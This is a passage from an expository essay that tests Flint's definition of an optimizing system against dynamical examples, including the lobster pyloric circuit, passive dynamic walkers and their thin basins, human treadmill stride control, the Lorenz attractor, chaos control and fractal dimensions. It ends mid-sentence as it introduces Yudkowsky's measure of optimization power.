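The total fatigue s of the two cells obeys ds/dt = 1 − s, whichever cell is active. If a disturbance moves the total away from 1, the deviation shrinks to a third of its size in 1.1 seconds and to a ninth over a full cycle. The rhythm is therefore a limit cycle, with a Floquet multiplier of 1/9 across it. As in other cycles, a disturbance also shifts the timing. Adding 0.1 to the active cell's fatigue when g is 0 makes the next swap, and every later one, come about a tenth of a second early.

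The rhythm depends on the strength of the inhibition. If the silent cell can take over only when g is larger than 1, the other cell stays active permanently, because g never gets that large.

Some circuits use rebound as well as fatigue, or instead of it. A cell with this property fires a burst when inhibition ends, so the inhibition itself prepares the next burst. (Neuroscientists use the term winnerless competition for circuits in which several groups of cells take turns and none stays dominant.)

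### Many circuits with the same rhythm

A circuit in the lobster's stomach ganglion produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts in a fixed order about every 1.5 seconds. A pacemaker group bursts by itself and inhibits the other two kinds, which can then fire on rebound.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses, the connections between neurons. They used five or six versions of each neuron and five or six strengths for each synapse. The strengths ranged from zero to enough to hold the receiving neuron at a nearly fixed voltage. The combinations made 20,250,000 circuits.

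About 4 million of these, or 20 per cent, produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. Fifteen features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, had to lie within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Of all the circuits, 452,516, or 2.2 per cent, passed.

The successful circuits differed widely. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh, between the two kinds of follower neuron, had to be weak. Prinz and colleagues show two circuits with very similar bursts in which every conductance they display differs by a factor of three or more. When they required all 15 features to match a chosen rhythm to within 10 per cent, they still found 207 to 633 circuits, depending on the rhythm.

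The 2.2 per cent is a proportion of circuit settings, not the ratio of a small target to a large basin. Each simulation tracked the voltages of one circuit while its settings stayed fixed, so nothing moved a faulty circuit toward a working one. The percentage also depends on which strengths the researchers chose to test, most of which were about three times the one before.

Prinz and colleagues do suggest that living animals have such a process. Neurons can change their conductances in response to their own activity, and the researchers propose that the animal may regulate the performance of the whole network. If so, the set of working circuits would be a target in Flint's sense, and two lobsters could reach it with very different settings.

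Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues, in *Models wagging the dog*, question whether a database of models can adequately show how much real circuits vary. The simulations establish that widely different circuits can produce the rhythm, but not that lobsters have such circuits. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* tested 100 models with different parameters and similar rhythms, and found that the rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves.

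### One step of a passive walker

Walking does not require a rhythm generator. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a machine with stiff legs, curved feet and a hinge at the hip that walks down a gentle ramp. Gravity supplies all the power for the gait, although small motors lift the feet clear of the ground. McGeer started the machine by hand at the top of the ramp, and it settled into a steady gait within a few steps.

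A step begins when the front foot lands. The leg on the ground, called the stance leg, pivots over its foot like an upside-down pendulum, while the other leg swings forward like an ordinary pendulum. The hip rises, passes over the stance foot and descends, ending slightly lower than it began because the ramp slopes downward. The swinging foot then hits the ground without bouncing. The impact removes some of the energy of motion, the legs switch roles, and the next step begins.

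The energy budget is easiest to calculate for the simplest walking model, which Garcia and colleagues introduced in 1998. It consists of two stiff legs, a heavy hip and feet of negligible mass. Let E be the kinetic energy just after a heel strike, G the energy that gravity adds during a step, and q the fraction of kinetic energy that remains after the impact. Then

E(next) = q(E + G).

In this model q is the squared cosine of the angle between the legs at impact, so longer steps lose more energy. On a slope of 0.004 radians (about a quarter of a degree), the legs are 0.307 radians apart at impact in the steady gait, so q is 0.91. A 70 kg walker with one-metre legs gains about 0.84 joules from gravity in each step. Gain and loss balance when the energy just after heel strike is 8.4 joules.

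This map has the same form as the pendulum clock's, with the slope in place of the sinking weight. If the angle between the legs were fixed, as in a wheel with spokes and no rim, each step would multiply a deviation in energy by q. In a walker the angle can also change, so McGeer calculated a Poincaré map for three quantities at the start of each step: the angle between the legs and the speed of each leg.

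For his machine on a 2.5 per cent slope, the multipliers were 0.70, −0.05 and −0.83. The first applies mainly to errors in forward speed, which halve in about two steps. The second applies to errors in the motion of the swinging leg, which almost disappear after one step. The third applies to a mismatch between step length and speed, which takes about four steps to halve. Because this multiplier is negative, the steps are alternately too long and too short.

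McGeer also considered an ideal walker whose feet are sections of a wheel's rim. Support passes from one foot to the other without an impact, so the walker loses no energy and needs no slope. But its speed multiplier is exactly 1, so after a push it keeps walking at the new speed, just as the satellite stays on its new orbit. Other walkers return to a single speed because they lose energy at heel strike. In one series of McGeer's calculations, the multiplier rose from 0.2 for point feet to 1 for a full wheel, while the slope needed to keep walking fell to zero.

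Later machines walked without motors. Collins, Wisse and Ruina (2001) built a walker with knees and swinging arms that weighs 4.8 kg and moves at about 0.51 metres per second down a 3.1-degree slope. It uses 1.3 watts, the rate at which gravity does work on it as it descends.

Some walkers are stable only while walking. Coleman and Ruina (1997), in *An Uncontrolled Toy That Can Walk But Cannot Stand Still*, describe a two-legged toy that topples from every standing position but walks stably downhill. Their simulations had not predicted this stability, so the mathematical account of the toy was incomplete.

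### A very thin basin

A passive walker recovers from small errors but falls easily. McGeer found that the swinging leg's starting speed can vary widely, but many passive walkers tolerate an error of only a few per cent in the stance leg's speed.

After heel strike, the hip has to rise over the stance foot, which takes about 7.6 of the 70 kg walker's 8.4 joules. If the stance leg starts at the usual angle but 4.4 per cent too slowly, the walker does not reach the top and falls backward. If it starts too fast, the swinging leg may not get in front in time to stop the walker from falling forward.

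In 2001, Schwab and Wisse calculated the whole basin of the simplest walker. *How to Keep From Falling Forward* (Wisse, Schwab and colleagues, 2005) explains the method. The angle and speed of the stance leg together describe this model's state at the start of a step. The researchers divided the plane of these two numbers into small cells, calculated which cell one step leads to from the centre of each, and followed the resulting chains until they ended in a fall or a repeating gait.

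The basin is a very thin strip. Wisse and colleagues compare its area with that of the largest basin that any control of the swinging leg could achieve. This largest basin contains every state in which the walker moves fast enough to pass over its foot but not so fast that the foot leaves the ground. On a slope of 0.004 radians, the uncontrolled basin covers 0.3 per cent of this largest basin.

Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues (2014), in *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking*, attribute the basin's thin shape to the instability of the upright position, where small deviations grow exponentially. On the 0.004 slope, a step lasts long enough for a deviation to grow nearly fiftyfold, so only a thin band of starting states leads to a proper landing. To take a second step, the walker has to land inside the same band. Each further step rules out more of the band,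 leaving a V-shaped basin with fractal-like slits.

Because of the slits, a walker can survive a larger push but fall after a smaller one. McGeer found the same effect when he calculated how the walker responds to a push at the hip in mid-stride. As the push gets larger, bands that the walker survives alternate with bands that make it fall.

The slope also determines what kind of attractor the walker has. Obayashi and colleagues report that on slopes below 0.015 radians, the simplest walker has a stable gait that repeats every step. At 0.016 the gait repeats every two steps, and at 0.0178 every four. At 0.019 it is chaotic, yet the walker does not fall. The basin is thin in all of these cases and changes much less than the attractor does. On steeper slopes the attractor disappears.

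Wisse and colleagues found a simple way to enlarge the basin, which is to move the swinging leg forward quickly and then hold it at a moderate angle, ready to catch the body. In their model, a damped spring at the hip pulls the leg toward this position, and each heel strike switches the spring to the other leg. A stiffer spring enlarges the basin, which can eventually cover the entire region that swing-leg control could achieve. The steady gait stays nearly the same, so in Flint's terms the spring makes the walker more robust without giving it a new target.

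The method cannot prevent a backward fall if the walker is too slow to pass over its foot. The model's legs have no mass, so moving one cannot add the missing energy.

The researchers tested the idea on Mike, a 7 kg robot with air-powered muscles. Its only feedback comes from switches under its feet, which trigger the muscles once per step. With the hip muscles below 0.35 megapascals, Mike could not walk steadily even on a level floor. At higher pressures, which make the hip stiffer, it could step down from greater heights without falling. The researchers could not map the robot's basin, so they confirmed only that it grew in one direction.

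### What multipliers reveal about falls

Researchers can also estimate multipliers for people. They record the body's state at the same point of every stride and fit a linear map from the deviation in one stride to the deviation in the next. Anyone who walks steadily during the recording will produce estimates below 1 in absolute value, so this result alone is not very informative.

Differences between people are hard to measure because every stride adds a random disturbance. If the true multiplier is 0.5 and a recording contains 100 strides, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.09 even in the simplest case of a single variable, so 0.5 and 0.6 would be difficult to tell apart.

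Even a precise estimate of how quickly small deviations shrink would be an uncertain guide to the risk of falling, because a trip or slip may push the body a long way from its usual gait. Recovery then depends on whether the body remains inside the basin of attraction. In McGeer's calculations, a walker whose step-length error decays slowly, or even grows slightly, may withstand a harder knock than one that recovers faster from small errors.

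### Which deviations people correct

The fitted maps treat one repeating gait as the target. But a person on a treadmill can keep to the average speed set by the belt with either short, quick strides or long, slow ones.

Dingwell, John and Cusumano (2010), in *Do Humans Optimally Exploit Redundancy to Control Step Variability in Walking?*, recorded stride length L and stride time T while healthy people walked at five speeds, from 80 to 120 per cent of the speed they preferred. In a plot of L against T, all strides that match a belt speed v lie on the line

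L = vT.

A deviation along this line leaves the speed unchanged, while one across it makes the walker too fast or too slow. At 1.21 metres per second, for example, the average stride in the researchers' model was 1.337 metres long and took 1.105 seconds. If a stride is 2 per cent longer and takes 2 per cent more time, the speed is still 1.21 metres per second, but if the longer stride takes the usual time, the speed rises to 1.23.

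After putting stride length and time on comparable scales, Dingwell and colleagues found that strides varied far more along the line than across it. After a stride that was too fast, the next tended to be slightly too slow, so people corrected errors in speed immediately but slightly overcorrected. Deviations along the line persisted over several strides.

The task did not require this pattern, since people only had to stay on the belt. The researchers tested this by shuffling the recorded stride lengths and times independently. The shuffled sequences kept the same averages and variability, and none would have carried a walker off the treadmill, but they scattered about equally along the line and across it. Saving energy does not explain the pattern either. Equal percentage changes in stride length and stride time require about the same extra energy, so a walker who only tried to save energy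 would show no such preference for the line.

Three models helped show how strong the control was. The first corrected only errors in speed, and its stride length and time wandered much more than those of real walkers. The second also pulled each stride weakly toward a preferred length and time, which brought the variability close to the human values. Only the third, which kept this weak pull but slightly overcorrected errors in speed, reproduced walkers' tendency to follow a fast stride with a slow one.

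Deviations across the line have a small negative multiplier, while deviations along it have a larger positive one that is still below 1. The target looks like a family of gaits with the same speed over a few strides, but over many strides the weak pull along the line draws the walker towards one gait in that family. Without this pull, the multiplier along the line would be exactly 1, and the whole family would be the target.

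This family can be a target, unlike the satellite's family of orbits. Most combinations of stride length and time do not match the belt's speed, and people who stray from the matching ones return to them within a stride or so.

The target also depends partly on the treadmill, which sets a speed that a person walking outdoors could change. The correction works better in some conditions than in others. *Reliability and Minimum Detectable Change of Temporal-Spatial, Kinematic, and Dynamic Stability Measures* cites an experiment in which a mental challenge made young adults' strides vary more in the direction that changes speed.

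### Repeating up to a shift

Correcting a speed error does not undo its effect on position. A stride 2 per cent too long carries the walker 2.7 cm forward on the treadmill, and the walker stays there if the next stride has exactly the right speed. If each later stride instead overcorrects the previous error by a tenth, the final shift is still 2.4 cm.

Dingwell and colleagues observed this drift. People's positions on the belt wandered almost like a random walk, in which changes accumulate and nothing restores the starting point. The researchers concluded that people do not tightly control their position.

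Even without such errors, a person walking over ground never returns to an earlier state if the state includes position. After one stride of duration T and length L,

body shape(t + T) = body shape(t),
position(t + T) = position(t) + L,

where "body shape" includes the speeds of the limbs as well as their angles. This is periodicity up to a shift. The trajectory is not closed, and it does not stay in a bounded region, so it does not meet the definition of a limit cycle or an attractor.

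On flat, uniform ground, the rule that determines the next stride is the same at every place and in every direction, so we can leave position and heading out of the state. In the remaining variables, the gait is an ordinary closed orbit, and it makes sense again to ask about its basin and multipliers. Omitting position and heading also works for the gliding patterns in Lenia, a simulation in which smooth shapes move across a grid.

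Disturbances can still change position and heading, even though the cycle leaves them out. After a push from the side, a walker may take two awkward steps and then return to a normal stride, but on a path that points 5 degrees to the left. Nothing in the gait restores the old direction, so the change is permanent. After another 100 metres the walker is 8.7 metres from the original line, and the gap grows in proportion to the distance walked.

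A push can therefore leave lasting changes in a walker's step timing, position and heading, even after its gait has fully recovered. Changing any of these turns one possible walk into another equally possible one, but uneven ground can break this equivalence. On a ramp, for instance, a passive walker's heading can affect its gait because facing downhill differs from facing across the slope.

To return to a particular place or direction, a walker needs a reference outside the gait, as a clock needs a time signal. A person heading for a door can see that it is no longer straight ahead and turn back toward it. On a treadmill, the ends of the belt provide the reference. In the 2010 study, they were 86 cm in front of and behind the centre, and most of the drifting stayed within the middle third of the belt. A random walk would eventually reach one end, so in a long enough session people must sometimes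 correct their position, even if only loosely.

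## Chaotic attractors and what stays predictable

When the simplest walking model has a chaotic gait, two walkers that start almost identically soon take quite different steps, but their steps stay within the same range. The best-known example of chaotic motion comes from the weather.

### The Lorenz equations

Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, studied a layer of fluid that is warmer at the bottom than at the top. Warm fluid rises, cool fluid sinks, and the layer can start to circulate. He reduced this motion to three variables. The first, x, gives the strength and direction of the circulation, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the temperature departs from a steady decrease with height. With the parameter values he chose, which have since become standard, the equations are

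dx/dt = 10(y − x),
dy/dt = 28x − y − xz,
dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z.

The system has three fixed points. At the origin the fluid does not circulate, and at (8.49, 8.49, 27) and (−8.49, −8.49, 27) it circulates steadily in opposite directions. All three are unstable, so a typical trajectory cannot come to rest at any of them.

It cannot escape to infinity either. Let V be the squared distance from the point (0, 0, 38). Its rate of change works out as

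dV/dt = −2[10x² + y² + (8/3)(z − 19)² − 2888/3].

At a distance of 40 or more from that point, the squares outweigh the constant, so V decreases. Every trajectory therefore enters a ball of radius 40 and stays inside.

Inside the ball, the volume of any cloud of starting states shrinks by a factor of nearly a million per unit of time. Lorenz pointed out that the cloud can flatten into a surface instead of shrinking to a point.

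### Stretching and folding

In Lorenz's simulation, the state spiralled outward around one of the steady circulations, then crossed over and spiralled outward around the other, switching between them at irregular intervals. Each circuit took about 0.7 time units. He recorded the highest value of z in each circuit and found that one peak determined the next almost exactly. The state crossed over whenever a peak exceeded about 38.5 and otherwise stayed on the same side.

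To explain the irregularity, he rescaled the peaks to lie between 0 and 1 and simplified the rule to

m(next) = 2m if m is below ½,
m(next) = 2 − 2m if m is above ½.

This map stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it back on itself. The stretching doubles any small difference between two peaks on every circuit, and the folding keeps both peaks within the interval.

In Lorenz's printed results, for example, a peak of 38.4 led to one of 44.3 on the same side, whereas a peak of 38.5 led to one of 45.0 on the opposite side. The two trajectories had passed the unstable state of rest on different sides.

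In the simulation, the trajectory seemed to lie on two surfaces that merged, although trajectories cannot merge. Lorenz concluded that the surfaces only come extremely close together. Following them around one circuit shows that each is a pair of surfaces, and a second circuit shows that each of those is also a pair. The same reasoning applies to every further circuit, so there must be infinitely many thin layers.

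### Tucker's proof

Lorenz considered his evidence strong but not a proof, because he had calculated only a finite stretch of one trajectory, with rounding errors. A longer calculation would not have been a proof either, because a trajectory can look irregular for a very long time before it settles into a cycle, and a computer that stores a fixed number of digits must eventually repeat itself whether or not the true trajectory does.

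Tucker (2002) gave the proof nearly four decades later, in *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem*. He looked at trajectories each time they crossed the plane z = 27 from above. He covered part of the plane with small rectangles, and his program calculated where all the trajectories starting in each rectangle could next cross the plane.

Tucker's program stored every number as a lower and an upper bound and rounded the bounds outward, so the true result always lay between them. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) notes that chaotic systems are especially hard to analyse this way. Stretching widens the bounds as the calculation proceeds, so the program had to keep splitting rectangles that grew too large. Near the origin, where the motion becomes very slow, Tucker replaced the step-by-step calculation with formulas whose errors he could bound.

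The calculations showed that trajectories starting in the covered region return to it, except those that run into the origin. They also showed that small displacements in a certain range of directions eventually grow exponentially.

Tucker then had to rule out that some smaller part of the set attracts trajectories by itself. A short line of starting states in the plane tends to stretch with each circuit, but it breaks in two if it meets the trajectories that run into the origin, because the states on either side go different ways. He showed that a piece more than doubles in length before it can break again. The longer piece therefore always outgrows the line it came from, and this continues until a piece stretches across the region.

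The theorem establishes that the Lorenz attractor exists at the standard parameter values and persists if the coefficients change slightly. The attractor draws in all starting states except a set of zero volume, which includes the two steady circulations because they do not change over time.

Immler has since described a long-term project to formally verify a program that can certify Tucker's computations. *Computer assisted proof of the existence of the Lorenz attractor* (2017) proves that another three-variable system, the Shimizu–Morioka system, has the same type of attractor as the Lorenz system.

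### Convergence to the set, divergence within it

Since the system has three variables, it has three Lyapunov exponents. The largest, computed numerically, is about 0.906. The second, for displacements along the trajectory, is zero, as on a limit cycle. The three must add up to the rate at which volumes change, −13.67, so the third is about −14.57.

Over a circuit of 0.7 time units, a small deviation in the stretching direction typically grows by a factor of about 1.9, while one in the contracting direction shrinks by a factor of about 27,000. A push usually has a component in each direction, so after one circuit the state is practically back on the attractor, but its distance from where it would have been without the push has nearly doubled.

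After a small disturbance, a system's distance from its attractor shrinks to zero, whether that attractor is a limit cycle or the Lorenz attractor. Its distance from where it would have been without the disturbance levels off on a limit cycle, but on the Lorenz attractor it grows until it is comparable to the size of the attractor.

Some pushes have no lasting effect. *Statistical properties of Lorenz like flows, recent developments and perspectives* describes a family of leaves that the flow contracts, so two states on the same leaf converge and end up in step, like two states on one isochron. These leaves are curves, whereas the isochrons around a limit cycle in three dimensions are surfaces, so a random push is even less likely to keep a state on its leaf than on its isochron. States on neighbouring leaves separate exponentially.

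### Chaotic and strange are different properties

David Ruelle and Floris Takens introduced the term "strange attractor", as *Computer experiments and visualization in mathematics and physics* (2022) recounts. "Strange" now usually describes an attractor's shape, while "chaotic" describes the motion on it. The Lorenz attractor is both, but neither property implies the other.

To construct a strange attractor that is not chaotic, take a fractal curve drawn around a cylinder, such as the graph of

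W(θ) = cos(2πθ) + 2^(−1/2) cos(4πθ) + 2^(−1) cos(8πθ) + …,

where θ is the fraction of a turn around the cylinder. The curve is continuous but jagged at every magnification, and its fractal dimension is 1.5. At each step, let the state move a fixed irrational fraction of a turn around the cylinder, and let its height above or below the curve halve:

θ(next) = θ + ω,
h(next) = W(θ + ω) + ½[h − W(θ)].

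The curve attracts every state. No smaller part of it attracts by itself, because the irrational rotation eventually brings a state close to every point of the curve. But the motion on this strange attractor is not chaotic, because two states on the curve always stay the same fraction of a turn apart, so states that start close together stay close.

The example is contrived, because the rule already contains the fractal, but it proves that the two properties differ. The reverse case is easier to find. Lorenz's simplified map of peaks doubles small errors at every step, yet its typical trajectories fill the whole interval from 0 to 1, which is not fractal.

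### The forecast horizon

If a small error grows at the average rate of 0.906, it reaches a given tolerance after a time of about

T = ln(tolerance / initial error) / 0.906.

An initial error of one millionth therefore reaches size 1 after about 15 time units, or some 20 circuits. Reducing the initial error a thousandfold adds only 7.6 time units. Each further factor of a thousand again adds 7.6, so the forecast horizon grows very slowly as measurements improve. (The formula is an average. Errors grow faster in some parts of the attractor than in others, and they stop growing exponentially once they are large.)

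For comparison, if the only error in forecasting a clock is in its rate, measuring the rate a thousand times more accurately makes the forecast good for a thousand times as long.

The same formula gives how long a computer simulation can stay accurate. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, which is enough for roughly 41 time units. To reach time 1,000, the initial error has to be below about 10^(−393), far smaller than the error in any possible measurement of a real fluid. *A comment on the arguments about the reliability and convergence* (2014) reports a reliable solution over that interval, confirmed by a calculation with 800 digits.

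Lorenz concluded that nobody can predict the weather in the sufficiently distant future without exact knowledge of the present. He could not determine from his equations how distant that was for the real atmosphere, and he allowed for anything from a few days to a few centuries.

Much remains predictable beyond the horizon. The state will be close to the attractor and keep switching between the two directions of circulation. Once someone measures a new peak, Lorenz's rule gives a good estimate of the next one. Long-run averages can also be predictable. Durstewitz and colleagues argue that in many practical situations such statistics matter more than the exact sequence of events.

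### Flint's billiard table

Flint's reason for excluding the billiard table is its sensitivity: a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest.

The paths of billiard balls are very sensitive to small errors. Suppose one ball hits another almost head-on and the second then rolls a metre. If the first ball's path is off by a small amount, the point of contact shifts, and the second ball ends up off course by about 17 times as much, because a metre is about 17 ball widths. After four such collisions, an error of a thousandth of a millimetre has grown to about 9 centimetres. That is more than the width of a ball, so the next collision may not happen.

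But friction stops the balls wherever they are. If the target is the set of all resting arrangements, the system reaches it with or without the nudge. In *The ground of optimization*, Flint accepts this kind of target for a tree. Cutting off branches changes the tree's final shape, but he still counts the tree as an optimizing system because it grows toward one of the many configurations in which it has reached its maximum size. By the same reasoning, a disturbed billiard table can settle into a different resting arrangement and still reach its target.

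If a configuration consists only of the balls' positions, the set of resting arrangements is not small, because the balls can come to rest almost anywhere on the table. The target is then no smaller than the basin, and the table fails for the same reason as the bottle cap. Unlike Flint's argument, this one does not depend on sensitivity.

It also conflicts with Flint's treatment of a ball in a valley, where he counts a change in velocity as a disturbance. If the state includes velocities, describing 16 balls takes 64 numbers, ignoring spin, with two for each ball's position and two for its velocity. When the balls are at rest, the 32 velocity numbers are all zero, so the resting states have zero volume in the state space. The table then meets his definition after all, but only in the weak sense that the balls stop.

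Whether the Lorenz system counts as an optimizing system also depends on the choice of target. The system approaches its attractor from almost every starting state and returns to it after a push, so the attractor qualifies as a target. But even a tiny push makes the system miss a particular point on the attractor at a particular time. Sensitive dependence therefore rules out some targets but does not alone disqualify a system.

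Flint also mentions chaos when discussing well-posedness, a standard requirement for mathematical models. One condition of well-posedness is that solutions change continuously with the starting state, which he describes as behaviour that is "not too chaotic". The Lorenz equations are well-posed and meet this condition, because for any fixed time, however late, a small enough initial error keeps the later error as small as one likes. The initial accuracy required may be impractical, as the calculation to time 1,000 shows.

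### Controlling chaos

The Lorenz attractor contains infinitely many periodic orbits, all of them unstable. In the simplified map, a peak of 2/3 repeats at every circuit, and the peaks 2/5 and 4/5 alternate. Lorenz estimated that the 2/3 peak corresponds to an actual peak of about 39.8. His simulation came close to this repeating orbit, with successive peaks of 39.7, 39.9, 39.4, 40.5 and 38.4. The deviations from 39.8 alternated in sign and grew from 0.1 to 1.4 within four circuits, and then the trajectory moved away from the orbit.

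Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, proposed a way to hold a system on such an orbit with very small adjustments. A controller first records the system's crossings of a surface, as in a Poincaré map, and finds an unstable orbit in the data. It waits until the system happens to come near that orbit, then slightly changes an adjustable parameter, such as the heating of a fluid, so that the next crossing lands at a point from which the system approaches the orbit by itself.

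The simplified map shows how little effort this takes. Let e be the deviation from the peak of 2/3, and let p be a small adjustment that raises the next peak. Then

e(next) = −2e + p.

Setting p = 2e cancels the deviation. If p is limited to 0.01 in either direction, the controller can act only when e is at most 0.005. An uncontrolled trajectory enters that range about once every 200 circuits, so it may take a long time for control to begin. After that, the controller only has to cancel each new error while it is tiny. Without control, an error of one millionth would grow past 0.005 after 13 circuits.

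Smaller adjustments generally mean a longer wait. Ott and colleagues tested the method on the Hénon map, a chaotic system with two variables. With commonly used parameter values, their formula implies that halving the largest allowed adjustment makes the average wait about 2.3 times as long. Noise can also knock the system off the chosen orbit. The trajectory then wanders chaotically until it comes close enough for the controller to bring it back, so the method works well only if noise rarely knocks the system off the orbit.

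Liu and Barabási (2016), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, reproduce a simulation of the Hénon map in which the controller changes a parameter by less than 1 per cent. The trajectory moved chaotically for 86 steps before the controller brought it under control on the 87th. They also list successful experiments with a vibrating magnetic ribbon, an electronic circuit, a laser, a chemical reaction and a loop of fluid driven by heat. The controller can estimate everything it uses from the system's past behaviour, so it does not need the system's equations. Researchers often reported slow convergence.

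In 1992, Kestutis Pyragas published an alternative method that does not require knowing where the orbit lies. The controller compares the present state with the state one period earlier and adjusts the system in proportion to the difference. When the motion repeats, the difference is zero and the adjustments stop. The method works only for a limited range of parameters, and in its original form it fails for highly unstable orbits.

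### A choice of targets

Chaos control makes a system retargetable, much like Flint's example of a robot whose goal depends on a few memory cells. A controller stores a few numbers that describe the chosen orbit, and if someone replaces them with numbers for another orbit, the same equipment settles into that one instead. In an early experiment, researchers switched a chaotic system at will between an orbit that repeated every cycle and one that repeated every two cycles.

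A system with a stable cycle offers no such choice. For example, a slightly heavier weight leaves a pendulum clock on nearly the same cycle. In a chaotic system, a tiny, well-timed adjustment can make a large difference because of the same sensitivity that makes long forecasts unreliable. Ott and colleagues therefore suggest that engineers might deliberately make a system chaotic if it has to serve several purposes.

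Retargetability is a property of the chaotic system and its controller together. Without a controller, the Lorenz system returns to the same attractor, and by Tucker's theorem a small change in its coefficients does not destroy that attractor. With small adjustments, the controller can only steer the system onto periodic orbits that the attractor already contains.

Ott and colleagues also speculate that the brains of higher animals may need chaos for the same kind of flexibility. They offer no biological evidence for this, and their numerical tests use only the Hénon map.

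## How small a periodic or chaotic target is

When a controller moves a chaotic system onto one of the periodic orbits inside its attractor, the target gets smaller, but Flint's definition gives no way to calculate how much. Several readers of *The ground of optimization* complained that it leaves "small" undefined. One asked whether a target that left out a single state would still qualify. Another thought that any target smaller than the basin should qualify, and that a system that brings nearly every state into its target is a strong optimizer. A third pointed out that without some limit, the target could include every direction in which a disturbed system might fly off.

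In a three-dimensional state space, a fixed point, a limit cycle and the Lorenz attractor all have zero volume, so volume cannot distinguish their sizes. The Lorenz attractor has zero volume because the flow keeps shrinking the volume of any cloud of states. The three sets differ only in how much of the space they appear to fill at limited precision.

### Counting boxes

Divide a region of state space into boxes of side ε, and let N(ε) be the number of boxes that contain part of the set. If the side of the boxes halves, a point still occupies one box, a smooth curve occupies about twice as many as before, and a smooth surface about four times as many. N(ε) therefore grows as ε^(−D), where D is 0 for the point, 1 for the curve and 2 for the surface. The box-counting dimension extends this to other sets:

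D₀ = the limit of ln N(ε) / ln(1/ε) as ε shrinks to zero.

Farmer, Ott and Yorke (1982), in *The Dimension of Chaotic Attractors*, illustrate dimension with the Cantor set, which is what remains after removing the middle third of an interval, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on forever. Two boxes cover the set if each is a third as long as the interval, four if each is a ninth as long, and eight if each is a twenty-seventh as long. The number of boxes doubles each time their length shrinks to a third, so the dimension is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63.

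Box-counting gives a box that the system enters once a century the same weight as one that it enters every minute. The information dimension takes the difference into account. If the system spends a share pᵢ of its time in box i, one replaces ln N(ε) in the definition with

I(ε) = the sum of pᵢ ln(1/pᵢ) over all boxes,

which measures the information needed to say which box the state is in. When all the shares are equal, I(ε) equals ln N(ε) and the two dimensions agree. When they are unequal, I(ε) is smaller.

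The correlation dimension gives often-visited boxes even more weight. It uses the probability that two states picked at random from a long trajectory lie within a distance ε of each other. Both fall in box i with probability pᵢ², so the busiest boxes count most. Rothman explains the idea by counting a point's neighbours. The number within a distance r grows in proportion to r if the points lie along a line, and to r² if they cover a surface. In *Estimating fractal dimensions*, Datseris, Kottlarz and colleagues (2021) note that the dimension never increases as the weight on busy boxes grows. The box-counting dimension is therefore the largest of the three and the correlation dimension the smallest, although they can coincide.

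### A dimension from stretching rates

Counting boxes directly takes a lot of data, because a trajectory may need a very long time to reach the boxes it rarely visits. James Kaplan and James Yorke proposed a shortcut that needs only the Lyapunov exponents. Farmer and colleagues give the reasoning for a map with two variables, and the same steps work for the Lorenz system.

Cover the attractor with N(ε) small cubes and follow them for a while. The flow stretches each cube by a factor a in one direction and squeezes it by a much larger factor c in another. Along the trajectory its length stays the same on average. The cube has turned into a thin sheet of length aε, width ε and thickness ε/c. To cover this sheet with cubes of side ε/c takes ac of them along its length and c across its width, or ac² in all. The sheets together still cover the attractor, because the flow carries the attractor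 onto itself. Therefore

N(ε/c) = ac² N(ε).

If N(ε) is proportional to ε^(−D), the left side is also c^D times N(ε). This gives c^D = ac², and so

D = 2 + ln a / ln c.

Both logarithms grow in proportion to time, at rates of 0.906 and 14.57. The dimension is therefore 2 + 0.906/14.57, or about 2.06. The 2 corresponds to a surface, and the remaining 0.06 reflects the attractor's infinitely many thin layers.

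For any number of variables, list the exponents from largest to smallest, and let k be the largest number of them that one can add up, starting from the top, before the total becomes negative. The Kaplan–Yorke formula is then

D = k + (λ₁ + … + λₖ) / |λₖ₊₁|.

For the circular limit cycle with exponents 0 and −2, k is 1 and the formula gives a dimension of 1, as it should.

The derivation assumes that all cubes stretch equally, but some parts of an attractor stretch more than others. The exponents are averages along a typical trajectory, so they mainly describe the regions where trajectories spend most of their time. Farmer and colleagues therefore state the formula as a conjecture about the information dimension, and only for typical attractors.

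One can easily build an exception by adding a fourth variable w to the Lorenz equations, with dw/dt = −0.5w and no connection to the other three. The exponents are then 0.906, 0, −0.5 and −14.57, and the formula gives a dimension of 3.03. But w decays to zero, so the true dimension is unchanged. The conjecture excludes such special cases.

For smooth invertible maps of the plane, Lai-Sang Young proved an exact formula for the information dimension in terms of the exponents and the entropy, which is the rate at which the motion produces new information. Her formula reduces to the Kaplan–Yorke formula when the entropy equals the positive exponent. Rufus Bowen and David Ruelle had already proved that equality for Axiom A attractors, on which stretching and squeezing happen everywhere at rates that never fall to zero. The Lorenz attractor is not Axiom A, because its trajectories pass arbitrarily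 close to the unstable rest state at the origin. Datseris and colleagues write that the general Kaplan–Yorke conjecture still has no formal proof.

However, the box-counting dimension has a proven upper bound. According to *The Geometry of Chaotic Dynamics* (2011), it is at most the largest value the Kaplan–Yorke formula gives when applied to the local stretching at each state. In *The Lyapunov dimension formula for the global attractor of the Lorenz system*, Leonov, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2015) prove an exact formula for a bound of this type over a range of parameter values that includes the standard ones. At the standard values the bound is about 2.40, which is the value the Kaplan–Yorke formula gives for the rates at the origin (11.83, −2.67 and −22.83).

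Direct estimates are much closer to the conjectured value. *Notes in Pure Mathematics & Mathematical Structures in Physics* (2021) gives the Lorenz attractor a correlation dimension of 2.05 ± 0.01 and a fractal dimension of 2.06 ± 0.01. Earlier, Russel and colleagues had counted boxes for five other examples, and the results agreed with the formula each time, in several cases to three significant figures. Farmer and colleagues found this puzzling because the formula is supposed to predict the information dimension, which is usually smaller than the box-counting dimension that the experiments measured.

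### Size in bits

A dimension describes how a target fills space, but Flint's condition compares the target with its basin. Eliezer Yudkowsky had already proposed a scale for such comparisons in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). One ranks all possible outcomes by preference and calculates

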